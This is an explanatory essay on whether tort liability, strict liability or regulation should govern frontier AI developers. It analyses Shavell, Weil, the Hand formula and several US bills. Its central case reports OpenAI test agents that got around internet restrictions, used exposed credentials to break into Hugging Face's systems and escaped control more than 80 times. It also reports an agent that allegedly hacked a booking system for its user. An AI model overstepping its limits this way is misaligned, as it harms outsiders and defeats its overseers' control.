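# Liability and state capacity as regulatory tools for frontier AI

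## Liability and government expertise as an alternative to prescribing methods

Under a liability-based approach to frontier AI, the government lets developers choose their own safety methods instead of prescribing them, and courts make developers pay for the harm they cause. The government keeps enough technical expertise to judge developers' conduct and to intervene where compensation after the harm would come too late. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train them. A break-in in July 2026 illustrates the problems this approach would have to handle.

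### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal without a person approving each step) broke into part of its internal systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff had found no tampering with public models and datasets, but they had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. They reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. Even with a log of more than 17,000 events, they could not tell whether the agents used a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its restrictions or an unrestricted open-weight model (one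 that anybody can download and run).

Neither was right, because the agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing how well several of its models could attack software, with its usual safeguards reduced, and a research model that it did not intend to release caused most of the damage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned from OpenAI who was responsible, about ten days after the break-in began.

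Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, anyone who loses at least $5,000 through unauthorised access to a computer can sue. But *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that laws of this kind usually apply only to someone who broke in on purpose or knowingly, which would be hard to prove against a company unaware of what its agents were doing. A negligence claim would not require that proof. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, pursued neither claim against OpenAI. On the day of OpenAI's announcement he said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By late July he was asking OpenAI for complete traces of the models' activity and $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't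 suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, seeking an injunction that would forbid the company to let an incident like the Hugging Face hack happen again. According to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the group has a stake in the case because responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. California's attorney general followed on 16 November with claims of unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants injunctions, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). His complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court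 counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, one five-hundredth of the value of the computing power Delangue had requested.

OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem and that the state had singled out OpenAI, according to CBS News in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on any of this when the state filed. Neither California suit seeks damages for Hugging Face's losses.

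### Who pays, and under what law

Several firms can be involved in one AI system. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service, and the user is the person or firm that uses the service. In the July case OpenAI filled all three roles, which makes the case simpler than most. When different firms fill the roles, contracts between them can shift the loss from one to another. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

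A contract of that sort does not cover outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test. Outsiders rely on tort law, which lets people sue for compensation from those who harm them, even without a contract. What they must prove depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, which courts judge from precedent, expert opinion and industry custom. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Product liability applies to makers and sellers when a defective product causes harm. It mixes the two standards in proportions that vary from state to state, despite its reputation for strictness, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

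Ordinary damages cover the victim's loss, while punitive damages add a further sum to punish or deter. A 2025 California law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

### Four instruments

Liability is one of four instruments a legislature could apply to a test like OpenAI's. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern a developer that wants to test how well its agents can attack software.

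| Instrument | What the law fixes | Example | How a failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed methods | The method or design a firm must use | Developers must run such tests on machines without internet access | An inspector finds a connected machine |
| Required safety plans | That the firm has a plan and keeps to it | Developers must publish a plan for containing agents under test, and follow it | Someone compares the plan with the practice |
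| Performance-based rules | The result a firm must achieve | No agent may reach a computer outside the test, by whatever means the developer prevents it | The regulator measures the result, or learns of an escape |
| Liability after harm | Who bears the loss | No rule in advance; if agents get out and damage another firm's systems, the developer pays | A victim sues |

Prescribed methods, also known as prescriptive regulation, are the easiest of these to check, but they also become outdated most easily. OpenAI had withheld internet access in many of the training runs and tests concerned, but its agents got around the restriction. An inspector applying the rule in the first row might well have found the laboratory compliant. A safety plan adapts better because the firm can revise it, but the firm then writes the standard by which others will judge it.

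Performance-based rules, like liability, let the developer choose the method, but a regulator can enforce them even when no one has been harmed. For example, it can fine a firm whose agents escaped without causing damage. Such rules require someone who can measure the result, and industries that have tried them have a mixed record of doing so.

Liability does not require anyone in government to know the right method beforehand. Developers may contain their agents however they like, and a court considers only what happened and, under negligence, how careful the developer was. A legislature can also combine liability with any of the other three approaches through a safe harbour, which protects a firm from liability if it meets stated conditions, such as having followed its published plan.

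### Shavell's comparison

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard way of choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Both aim to get firms to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. A regulator orders the precaution in advance, while under liability the firm takes it voluntarily because it expects to pay more in damages otherwise. If regulators knew everything, victims always sued and firms could always pay, either tool would work. Shavell asked which is weakened more when those conditions fail, and he identified four factors, two of which tend to favour liability and two regulation.

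Shavell started with the point that the party running a risky activity usually knows more than an agency does about its dangers and the cost of reducing them, so an agency that writes the rules will make some too strict and some too lax. He allowed for exceptions where a public body can fund research that no single firm would find worth paying for.

A frontier developer fits the general rule well. It has the model, the training records and the logs, and OpenAI's staff could go back through their agents' written reasoning to work out why they had misbehaved. But a developer may not act on the information it has. One OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how much the agents had been doing. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),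 reported several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A defender of liability would argue that the threat of large enough damages gets such warnings to leaders. It might, but it might also discourage staff from writing them down, since, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a company that investigates and documents its risks is creating evidence that a plaintiff can use to prove negligence. The exception that Shavell allowed may also apply here, because if every laboratory has this problem, an agency that collected reports from all of them could see a pattern that no single laboratory can.

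His second factor in favour of liability is the cost of running the system. Courts and lawyers cost money only after somebody suffers harm, and most claims settle before judgment. Under regulation, inspectors draw salaries and firms fill in forms whether or not anything goes wrong. This matters a great deal for everyday accidents, because no state could supervise every careless act. It matters less for frontier AI, because an agency would have only a handful of companies to watch, and a trial about how one of them trained its model would need expensive experts on both sides.

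Liability only partly deters a firm that could not pay the damages a court would award. Such a firm is called judgment-proof. The large frontier developers could pay for a break-in, but not for a pandemic that somebody engineered with their model's help. Such a pandemic is an uninsurable risk, a risk of harm so large that no firm, insurer or court could make the victims whole.

The last factor is the chance that no one sues the firm, because the victims never find out who harmed them, each lost too little to make a suit worthwhile, or the evidence has gone. Suppose a test carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so a precaution that removes the risk for $7 million is worth buying. If only half of such accidents end in a successful suit, the firm expects to pay $5 million in damages, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

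Those responsible for harm done by AI seem likely to escape liability, because victims may be unable to tell who or what caused it. Hugging Face could not identify the culprit even with a log of 17,000 events and its own AI specialists. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen by a thief using an AI system, and who may never learn that AI was involved. In May 2026 an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers only later tied the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI is investigating and has now notified dozens of third parties about what its agents did. Any victim that needed this notice to learn what had happened could not have sued without it.

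Shavell concluded that society should generally use both tools, relying on the courts for everyday accidents and on regulators for hazards such as pollution, where victims are scattered and the damage can exceed a firm's assets. Frontier AI developers have the kind of knowledge that he thought best left to liability, but the worst harms their systems could cause are ones he thought liability handles badly.

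### The argument in five premises

The case for a liability-based approach has five premises, which show whether it fixes the problem behind each of Shavell's two objections or assumes the problem away.

1. Developers know better than anyone else how to reduce the risks of their models.
2. If developers bear the cost of the harm they cause, they will reduce it.
3. Victims can trace harm to a developer and prove it in court.
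4. Developers can pay.
5. The state understands enough to judge what developers did, and to step in beforehand where the harm would be irreversible.

The reason for not prescribing methods is that developers are assumed to know more than the agency regulating them. If the agency knows as much as they do, it may as well write the rules. Liability works by making developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. Those expected damages shrink when victims cannot prove their cases or when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. They also depend on the people in charge seeing the danger, since an executive who sincerely believes that his model is harmless expects to pay nothing.

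Advocates of liability are most likely to overlook the state's need for its own experts, since the courts appeal to them partly because the state seems not to need any. But courts are part of the state, and a judge or jury has to decide whether a given test was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the skill, and they add that many of the experts who could help have close professional and social ties to the companies. The state lacks state capacity here, meaning the practical ability to find out, judge and act, as distinct from the legal power to do so. California's attorney general plainly has the legal power to sue OpenAI, but his figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the break-in, but OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13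 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had first got onto the internet in May. States that could find out for themselves would have less need to demand more transparency from OpenAI, as fifteen have done, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

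One proposal is to have government-approved private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check developers' safety practices. These bodies could supply technical judgment that courts and ministries lack, but they could not by themselves stop a dangerous deployment. Liability requires payment only after harm occurs, so where the harm would be irreversible, someone must have the authority to act beforehand.

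### Centrepiece or supplement

Two 2024 articles in the legal magazine *Lawfare* disagree about how far regulation of frontier AI can rely on tort law. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider tort law important but secondary, and say they would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one. This regulation would consist of safety standards that officials monitor and enforce, and perhaps licences required to develop or deploy the riskiest systems. Tort law fills the gap until such a regime exists.

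Once it exists, they would still keep tort law alongside it. Courts can judge each case on its facts when rule-writers have fallen behind the technology, and courts across many states are harder to lobby than one agency. Judges also treat a company's breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with every rule does not automatically protect a company from liability.

They doubt the second, third and fourth premises. Causation is hard to prove when developers, deployers and users all contributed to the harm. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Some harms, such as election interference, do not cause the kinds of injury or property damage for which anyone can sue. The law also develops slowly, with years or even decades between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Their most interesting objection is that some executives will not expect to be held liable.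 If liability is the only constraint, the companies that push ahead fastest will be those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should charge AI developers for the harm their systems cause. He starts from the premise that developers create risks for other people, which economists call a negative externality, and that the usual remedy is to make the developer bear the cost. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because emissions are easy to measure but a particular flood can't be traced to a particular emitter. For AI, Weil thinks nobody can measure how much risk a given training decision adds, but harm will often be traceable to a particular system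 and the people behind it.

Weil objects to prescribing methods because the agencies that would write the rules understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so no list of rules would ensure safety short of a ban beyond some level of capability. Rules are good at spreading practices that already work. To get companies to look for new ones, Weil wants strict liability, under which a developer keeps paying for any harm it has not found a way to prevent. He writes that his opponents concede this advantage to strict liability alone, but that overstates their concession. They say that negligence can also push a company past what regulation requires, because courts hold it to the standards of its industry. Negligence can therefore bring a laggard up to the level of its competitors, but it does little about a problem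 that none of them has solved, and Weil's argument is stronger on such problems.

Most of Weil's other replies amend the liability approach. If judge-made law is too slow, legislatures can write the liability rules in advance. If some executives don't see the danger, the law can require insurance that grows with the model's capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer must be persuaded before the model is released. If the worst harms are too large to pay for, courts can award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a developer pays for the risk it ran as well as the damage it did. Weil admits that the insurance requirement is something of a hybrid of liability and regulation. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since he also accepts that frontier models may need prescriptive security rules against foreign governments' hackers,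 and that the release of open-weight models may need direct regulation.

Any scheme requires someone to estimate the danger, and they still differ over who should do it and when. Weil prefers a jury to a regulator because a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, when more is known. The argument is good for accidents after which courts still function, but it depends on such accidents happening. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if small accidents, with damages the defendant can pay, are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

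OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", which is also Weil's term for cases where he would award punitive damages. The harm was limited and the company could pay for it. But courts award punitive damages to a plaintiff who has sued for a loss, and the obvious plaintiff asked for computing power instead of suing. If victims often prefer to settle privately with a developer, a legislature that adopted Weil's scheme would have to let somebody else, such as a state attorney general, claim the damages for the risk.

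## When a developer should have to pay

A developer that expects to pay for every accident will behave differently from one that expects to pay only for those caused by its carelessness. American courts apply each rule to different kinds of activity and mix the two for defective products. Members of Congress have made four proposals about which of these rules should apply to AI.

### Carelessness, abnormal danger and defect

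A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the harm. The argument is usually about the breach. To prove it, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to do something a reasonable firm would have done.

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Courts often follow the restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, whose current test has two parts. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with dynamite is the classic example. If a rock from the blast hits a passer-by, the blaster pays however careful he was. Strict liability covers only the kinds of harm that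 make blasting abnormally dangerous, so a passer-by hit by the blaster's parked lorry rolling away would still have to prove negligence.

Product liability requires a defect, which can be a manufacturing fault in a single item, an inadequate warning, or a bad design. Design matters most for AI models because every copy of a model is the same. In many states, a plaintiff who claims a design was defective must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would write nearly the same test into federal law. Other states use a looser test: a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

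The alternative has to be reasonable as well as safer. A car that could not exceed ten miles an hour would kill fewer people, but no court would fault a manufacturer for not selling one. In a case about an AI agent, the plaintiff's expert might propose a version that must ask a person before using any password it finds. The court would then weigh the accidents this prevents against the resulting loss of usefulness, much as it would in a negligence case.

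### The Hand formula

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L), and the burden of the precaution that would have prevented it (B). The owner is negligent if he omits a precaution for which

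B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $5 million on a precaution that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. The precaution avoids an expected loss of $10 million ($10 billion ÷ 1,000), which is more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent. If the harm then occurs, the developer owes $10 billion. If a further precaution cost $20 million and removed another 1-in-1,000 chance of the same harm, the developer could skip it without being negligent, and the victims would bear the loss from any accident it would have prevented.

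Juries rarely see the formula, which works better as an explanation of what courts do than as an instruction to them. In a trial about a frontier model, the sticking point would be the probability of harm. The precaution in the example is worth its cost if it lowers that probability by more than 1 in 2,000. If the defendant's expert persuades the jury that the reduction would have been only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss it would have prevented falls to $1 million, and omitting the precaution becomes reasonable. Harbour masters had seen many barges break loose, but nobody has a comparable record of attacks carried out with a frontier model's help, so two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of ten.

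### What strict liability adds

Suppose the developer has bought the $5 million precaution, and no known method would remove the remaining 2-in-1,000 chance of the same $10 billion harm. The expected loss is $20 million. Releasing the model would earn the developer $15 million after the cost of the precaution. The developer could instead spend $8 million on research before release, which would cut the chance of harm to 0.5 in 1,000 and the expected loss to $5 million.

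| Developer's choice | Expected profit under negligence | Expected profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $15 million | $15m − $20m = −$5 million |
| Do the research, then release | $15m − $8m = $7 million | $15m − $8m − $5m = $2 million |
| Do not release | $0 | $0 |

Under negligence, the developer releases the model immediately, because it has taken every precaution a court could expect and the victims would bear the remaining $20 million. Under strict liability, it does the research first, and if no such research were possible, it would not release the model.

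Shavell made the general argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). The harm from an activity depends on how carefully people do it and how much of it they do, which economists call the activity level. Negligence controls the care but usually not the amount. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court could in theory rule on those questions too, but it would have to know what every trip was worth to the driver. Under strict liability, the driver or developer pays for the harm he causes even if he was careful, so he has a reason to weigh those questions himself.

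Shavell also pointed out that under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own exposure to harm. This matters little for someone walking past a blasting site, but more for a company that leaves passwords accessible online. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials, among other things, to get past access controls, according to Dickinson Wright. Courts can partly address this problem by reducing the damages awarded to careless victims.

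### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's main argument is that negligence requires a standard for judging the developer's care, and frontier AI does not yet have one. Before GPT-5 came out, he predicted that OpenAI would probably not be liable if it did all the standard training and testing before release and someone then tricked the model into running an enormous internet scam. He thought this would hold even if the engineers knew their safeguards were unlikely to work. When nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, the plaintiff cannot show which reasonable step the developer missed.

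Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. Those owners could have bought radios, but no court can fault an AI developer for failing to use a safety method that nobody has invented.

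The plaintiff could argue instead that releasing the model at all was careless. Weil agrees that holding a model back is sometimes the responsible course, but he expects courts not to examine whether the decision to release was careless, just as they do not examine the decision to drive. Product liability does not easily solve this problem either, because a plaintiff who must describe a safer design needs the same invention, which does not yet exist.

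In some cases, negligence would work better than Weil suggests. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says a court can infer fault from a self-driving car running a red light, without access to the underlying data. This works because everyone knows what a car should do at a red light. Fault may be almost as clear when an agent breaks into a stranger's servers, but it is not clear when a model answers an ordinary chemistry question for someone who turns out to be a poisoner.

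Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger. Training a frontier model meets the requirement that the activity be uncommon, since so few companies do it, but using one is common. A court could define the activity either way, and courts long ago declined to treat driving, which is also common, as abnormally dangerous, although it kills people every day. The requirement of physical harm is another obstacle, since a scam or a data breach usually costs its victims only money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

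If Calo is right, strict liability will have to come from legislatures, which can choose how far it reaches. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. It would also allow class actions and void any contract that made somebody else reimburse the developer. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, recommends a narrower rule, under which developers and some deployers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. This rule avoids most arguments about whether AI in general is abnormally dangerous, because it leaves out everyday chatbot mistakes and covers weapons such as nerve gas, which nearly everyone would call abnormally dangerous.

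### The benefits a developer does not capture

Strict liability makes the developer pay for all the harm a model does, but the developer collects only part of the benefit. If research were not an option in the earlier example, and people other than the developer gained $10 million from the model, releasing it would be worth $15 million + $10 million − $20 million, or $5 million, to society. A strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $5 million, so it would not release the model. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations. If anything like that holds for a technology as general as AI, strict liability could stop a lot of useful work.

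Weil answers that customers can pay for the risk through higher prices, so liability slows a release only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits. This roughly accounts for benefits to customers, but not for benefits to people who buy nothing, such as patients who get a cheaper drug because a laboratory used the model. It also works badly for open-weight models, because their developers give the product away and have no price to raise.

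A better reply is that an exemption from damages is a strange way to reward these benefits. The exemption is worth most to the developer that does the most harm, and the people harmed pay for it. A government that wants more AI than the market supplies could subsidise the research or buy the services, and spread the cost over taxpayers. Private rewards also don't always fall short of social ones. Weil mentions winner-take-all races between companies, in which being a month ahead may be worth a great deal to the winner and very little to anyone else.

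That reply is less convincing where the government will not pay the subsidy. A legislature would then have to choose between too little AI and uncompensated victims. The right choice would depend on the size of the benefits to outsiders, which nobody has measured for frontier models. This is a reason to confine strict liability to the most dangerous uses, where the harm is likely to outweigh any benefits the developer does not capture.

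### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new liability rules would keep existing liability law but not write a special version for AI. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has drafted a federal statute that takes this approach. It would limit state rules about how developers design, train, test and release their models, while preserving laws that apply to everyone, including judge-made law, consumer protection and criminal law.

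In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Daniel Lyons (2025) argues that AI should be subject to the same liability rules as everything else. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same wrong whether the cause was a prejudiced supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. If the law imposes special liability on algorithms, employers will leave the decision to supervisors, who may be more prejudiced and are harder to test. Lyons also expects that large companies will absorb the cost of special rules while start-ups and nonprofits give up on AI.

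Lyons's argument is persuasive about discrimination, where the law already defines the wrong and an employer can compare an algorithm with the people it replaces. It does not settle the choice between negligence and strict liability, because both are part of existing law. A judge who treats frontier training as abnormally dangerous applies a general principle to a new activity, as he recommends. Where negligence law has no standard for a new kind of danger, applying it evenly will leave victims to bear the loss.

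The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and so has money at stake, wants to keep existing law and add several protections for developers. Its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* proposes a presumption that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt. Plaintiffs who challenge a model's design would have to identify a safer one whose benefits exceeded its costs. Lawmakers would consider capping damages, and each defendant would pay only for its own share of the fault.

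The firm concedes that developers can change a model and users cannot, but argues that holding developers liable for every misuse would make their products much less useful. A company could nearly eliminate the risk of illegal content by refusing whole categories of questions, but this would deny answers to doctors and novelists as well as criminals. Start-ups would suffer most because they cannot afford years of litigation, and the market would pass to what the firm calls a "liability cartel" of large incumbents.

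The presumption makes sense for a fraudster who asks a model to write fraudulent emails, but much less sense for agents. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user had not asked for a break-in, and presumably nobody designed the agent to commit one. Under the presumption, he would have to pay unless he could show that the developer was clearly responsible. The firm's example of such a case is a product intentionally designed to do wrong. The developer could have made break-ins less likely, but the presumption would have given it no reason to do so.

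The argument about start-ups is better, but it is about which companies the rule should cover. A law that applied only to frontier developers would exempt nearly every start-up.

### Four federal proposals

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act after the parents of two teenagers testified to a Senate committee, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The teenagers had killed themselves following conversations with chatbots. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, and for selling a product in a "defective condition" that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability on the last ground is strict, meaning it applies even if the developer took all possible care.

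The bill's strict liability may be weaker than it sounds, because the plaintiff still has to prove a defect and the bill does not define one for this purpose. For claims of careless design, it requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court might conclude that strict liability claims do not need an alternative design, or it might apply the usual test, in which case the plaintiff would again have to identify a safer design that no one has invented yet. The bill does help plaintiffs by allowing a court to infer a defect, without proof of any specific fault, if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause.

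The bill would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in. A strict liability claim concerns the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", but OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage. One section heading also refers to liability for harm to businesses, but the clause on who may sue lists only the federal attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company in Hugging Face's position might have to persuade an attorney general to sue.

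In other respects the bill is very broad. It covers almost any software that uses machine learning to make or assist decisions, so the worry about start-ups is a serious one here. It would also apply to harm done before it became law, as long as the suit was filed afterwards. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq criticises this as potentially unfair. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about defending drug and device manufacturers, objects that Congress would be basing the law on claims about chatbots that no court had yet upheld.

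In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Trump America AI Act. Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* that the draft's liability provisions resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, including the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. Both would also treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

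Hawley's later bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, deals only with hacking. At a hearing the day before they announced it, he said the principle should be that if you break it, you pay for it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. That principle is strict liability, but the bill would require a plaintiff or prosecutor to prove more. As MeriTalk describes it, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means ignoring a known danger. Courts would also face the problem Weil raises, of deciding which safeguards are reasonable when none is reliable. Still, the bill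 would close the gap in current hacking law for a company that did not intend its agents to hack.

The newest of the four is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

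| Proposal | Standard | Defendants | Claimants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Negligence for design and warnings; breach of express promises; strict liability for dangerous defects | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system, or that stand in for a developer who is insolvent or out of reach | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals, classes of individuals | Introduced in the Senate on 29 September 2025; sent to the Judiciary Committee |
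| Trump America AI Act | Negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty | Developers; deployers that substantially modify or intentionally misuse a system | People who suffer physical, financial, reputational or psychological harm, or damage to property | Discussion draft, released 18 March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness for operators; lack of reasonable safeguards for developers | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Prosecutors; federal and state attorneys general, who could sue to block hacking | Announced 1 October 2026; still pending in November |
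| CLAIM Act | Clearer liability for harm done by agents | Developers | Third parties harmed by agents | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |

None of them had become law by the middle of October 2026, when Congress was out of session until after the midterm elections.

### A duty before any harm

Under every standard discussed so far, a developer that skips the $5 million precaution will probably face no penalty, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 there is no accident and nobody sues. Its only incentive to take the precaution is the remaining case, in which it must pay $10 billion. Inspectors could create the same incentive with a much smaller penalty, and without waiting for an accident. If they caught half of all omissions, any fine above $10 million would make taking the precaution cheaper than skipping it. However, this works only if the inspectors know what the precaution is.

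California's legislature debated this in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. An earlier version would have let the state seek penalties from a developer that broke these rules even if no one was harmed.

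Anthropic objected to that in a letter to lawmakers in July. It wanted the bill to rely on deterrence, by holding companies liable for actual catastrophes they caused. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed, even if somebody else had misused its model. Anthropic argued against detailed rules, saying AI safety was so new that best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research".

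Weil agreed with much of this but argued that the last point counted against Anthropic's own proposal. If best practices are still being researched, a company could follow all of them, release a dangerous model, and owe nothing under Anthropic's standard. He also objected that nobody could sue if AI caused human extinction, a risk that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged in a signed statement. Weil would therefore award punitive damages after near misses.

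Legislators moved towards Anthropic's position. Under the final version, the attorney general could seek the largest penalties only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, though he could still ask a court to stop a violation. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. These stated objections had little to do with the timing of enforcement.

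Two years later Anthropic is asking for enforcement before harm. In October 2026 it confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill that would let the government block a dangerous model, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the model must pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would review each developer and report any such risk within 72 hours.

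This is a narrow power, and Anthropic has an interest in keeping it narrow. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The harder problem is that the department would have to show a judge that a disaster was likely before one had happened. It would face the same disagreement among experts that makes the Hand formula difficult to apply after a disaster.

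A duty to follow a published safety plan avoids that problem, because an auditor can establish a breach without estimating any probabilities. In June 2026 two members of the House released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, under which auditors would check the largest developers against their own plans every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By the sixth day at the maximum rate, a developer that had promised the $5 million precaution and left it out would owe more than the precaution would have cost. A developer would owe nothing under its plan for leaving out a precaution it had never promised, or for failing to look for a better method. Only liability would give it a reason to do more in those cases. Trahan, one of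 the two members behind the draft, released the CLAIM Act four months later.

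## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

Under negligence and strict liability alike, a developer pays only for harm it caused. A victim who sues over an AI system may have to answer three questions:

1. Would the harm have happened anyway?
2. If another person did the damage on purpose, is the developer still responsible?
3. Can the victim obtain the evidence?

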